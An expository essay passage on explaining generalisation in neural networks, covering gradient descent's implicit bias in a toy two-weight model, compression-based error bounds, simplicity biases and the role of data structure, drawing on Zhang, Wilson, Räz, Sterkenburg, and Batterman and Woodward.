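If many functions fit the training data, an explanation of generalisation has to include how training arrives at one of them. Take a model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with a single training example, *x* = (1, 1) and *y* = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions. Their predictions can differ on new inputs. For *x* = (1, 0), the weights (2, 0) predict 2, the weights (1, 1) predict 1, and the weights (2.5, −0.5) predict 2.5.

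Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.25, it moves to (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.875, 0.875), and approaches (1, 1). If it starts at (3, 0), it approaches (2.5, −0.5). The example and the form of the model alone therefore can't explain why the trained model predicts 1 for (1, 0). The explanans also has to include the training procedure and the starting weights, so the explanation is of the type {*M*, *O*} → *F*.

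Zhang and colleagues show that this holds for linear models in general. When gradient descent starts at zero and fits the data exactly, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0).

This explains which function training finds, but not why that function should be right about new inputs. The weights (1, 1) are correct for every input if *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, but if *y* = 2*x*₁, they give 1 at (1, 0), where the answer is 2.

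Which solution is smallest also depends on the units. If someone records the second input in units a tenth of the size, the same training example becomes (1, 10). Gradient descent from zero then approaches weights of about 0.02 and 0.2, and predicts 0.02 for (1, 0) instead of 1. Small weights are also not a reliable sign of good generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues transformed images of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model, the length of the smallest solution (the square root of the sum of squares) rose from about 220 to 390, yet the error on new digits fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

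### Was the puzzle overstated?

In 2024, Räz wrote that there were promising proposals but no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson thinks the mystery was exaggerated and that mathematics from long before the random label experiment already explains generalisation.

His recipe is a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. When points lie on a straight line, it fits that line because the line matches them with the smallest penalty, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. The same behaviour was surprising in the network, though nobody thinks that polynomials are mysterious.

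Wilson also uses a theorem about models that people can compress. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* training examples and fits into a file of *C* bits, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

√((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

Here is what this gives for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10:

| Contents of the file | Size in bits | Highest possible error rate |
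|---|---|---|
| A network compressed to 500 bytes | 4,000 | 17% |
| A network that reproduces labels of which 10% are randomly wrong | At least 39,000 | 52% or more |
| A network that reproduces entirely random labels | At least 166,000 | Over 100%, so no information |
| 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each, uncompressed | 53 million | Over 100%, so no information |

Unlike the VC dimension, this measure distinguishes true labels from random ones, because a list of random labels can't be compressed. The bound can also be surprisingly tight. Wilson cites a proof that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, again with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

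The second row of the table shows a weakness in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues found that networks could fit partly random labels perfectly and still learn the real pattern that remained. Performance on new pictures worsened only gradually as the researchers added noise, so 52 per cent is probably much too pessimistic for such a network. The theorem is better at explaining why networks do well after fitting clean data than why they do well after memorising some mistakes.

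Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is essential. Some researchers have trained networks by "guess and check", drawing weights at random until a set happens to fit the training data, and these networks did about as well on new data as ordinary ones. (Guessing is hopelessly slow for large networks, so the evidence presumably comes from small problems.)

The model with two weights behaves similarly. Suppose we draw both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only pairs that add up to almost exactly 2. These pairs cluster around (1, 1), and in half of them the first weight is between about 0.5 and 1.5. So gradient descent is needed to explain why the weights are exactly (1, 1), but not why they are usually near it. Other procedures also tend to produce weights near (1, 1), as long as they start from small weights or favour them.

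In large networks, the tendency may come mostly from the architecture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and measured a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a network equally likely to represent any function would almost always represent a very complicated one. They found that the networks have a bias towards simple functions that exactly cancels this growth. Roughly, if each extra bit of program length doubles the number of functions, it also halves the probability of each one.

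### Why a preference for simple functions should work

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may prefer simple functions, but they think this leaves a gap in the explanation. Classical theory has theorems that connect a simple *class* of models to good generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simple *individual* models in the newer explanations. They suspect that the word "simplicity" makes a large assumption about the data look like scientific good sense. Whether a model counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, much as the smallest weights depend on the units of the inputs.

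They apply this to the compression theorem as well. The theorem is informative only if models that fit the data can be compressed, which they regard as an assumption about the problem. For a particular trained network, anyone can check this by compressing the network, counting its mistakes and calculating the bound. The bound holds for any source of data, as long as new examples come from the same source. But showing that a network can be compressed doesn't explain why a compressible network exists for photographs of cats and ships.

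Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the claim that the world is simple too strong to base the explanation on. Simple patterns in data may instead come from how scientists collect and arrange it, although this is less plausible for text copied from the internet. A more modest approach is to study what a particular kind of data is like.

Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that a preference for small weights doesn't explain why networks generalise well on images unless it is combined with facts about the images themselves. For example, brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and these patterns look statistically similar at different scales.

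Suppose the two inputs in the small model are neighbouring pixels that show the same brightness apart from some noise, and *y* is twice that brightness. For a new pair, 1.1 and 0.9, the weights (1, 1) predict the correct value, 2.0, because the errors cancel, while the weights (2.5, −0.5) predict 2.3. Equal weights do better here because neighbouring pixels in images usually have similar brightness. There would be no reason to expect equal weights to do better for two unrelated inputs, such as income and missed payments.

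If the structure of images explains why networks succeed on them, networks should do worse on data without that structure, and Batterman and Woodward report that they do. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damien Teney and colleagues, which found that standard networks' preference for simplicity was close to ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables. This may be one reason collections of decision trees usually beat networks on tables.

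Räz's 2024 verdict therefore needs some revision. There is now a fairly good explanation of why a particular network did well rather than memorising its examples, at least if the labels were clean and the network can be compressed. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the same methods work on photographs, text and sound. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the debate "far from settled", and Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether training minimises any precise kind of complexity.

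### From general explanations to single outputs

In the model with two weights, the explanation of the whole predictor function connects to the explanation of a single prediction. The training procedure explains the weights, the weights determine the function, and the function entails the prediction of 1 for (1, 0). Räz points out that this last step is deductive. The toy lender's formula entails its decisions in the same way.

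The general explanations for large networks are about averages. An upper bound of 17 per cent on a network's error rate means that it will misclassify at most 1,700 of 10,000 new pictures on average, but the bound doesn't identify which ones. A refused loan applicant couldn't use a bound like this to find out whether her refusal was a mistake.

Räz also hopes that an explanation of generalisation would show when networks rely on *spurious features*, such as the grass in photographs of cows, so that people could tell when a network's success reveals something about the world. This depends on the kind of explanation. The compression theorem is about new examples from the same source as the training data, so it would apply equally to a network that recognises cows by the grass and one that recognises the animal. An explanation that includes the structure of the data is more likely to expose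 the problem, because it has to specify which patterns the network uses and where they occur.

Such an explanation may still not help anyone understand an individual output. Batterman and Woodward warn that the patterns networks use could be too complicated to translate into categories people recognise. They also think that explaining individual decisions would not automatically explain why networks work so well, because the first explanation is about one network and the second is about features that many networks share.

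Räz says that the levels are "not firmly integrated yet" because there is no consolidated theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues believe that one is emerging. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They want the theory of training to show when the assumptions of interpretability research are true, such as the assumption that each feature a network has learned corresponds to a direction in its internal activity. Theorists would first need a precise definition of a "feature", which they don't have.
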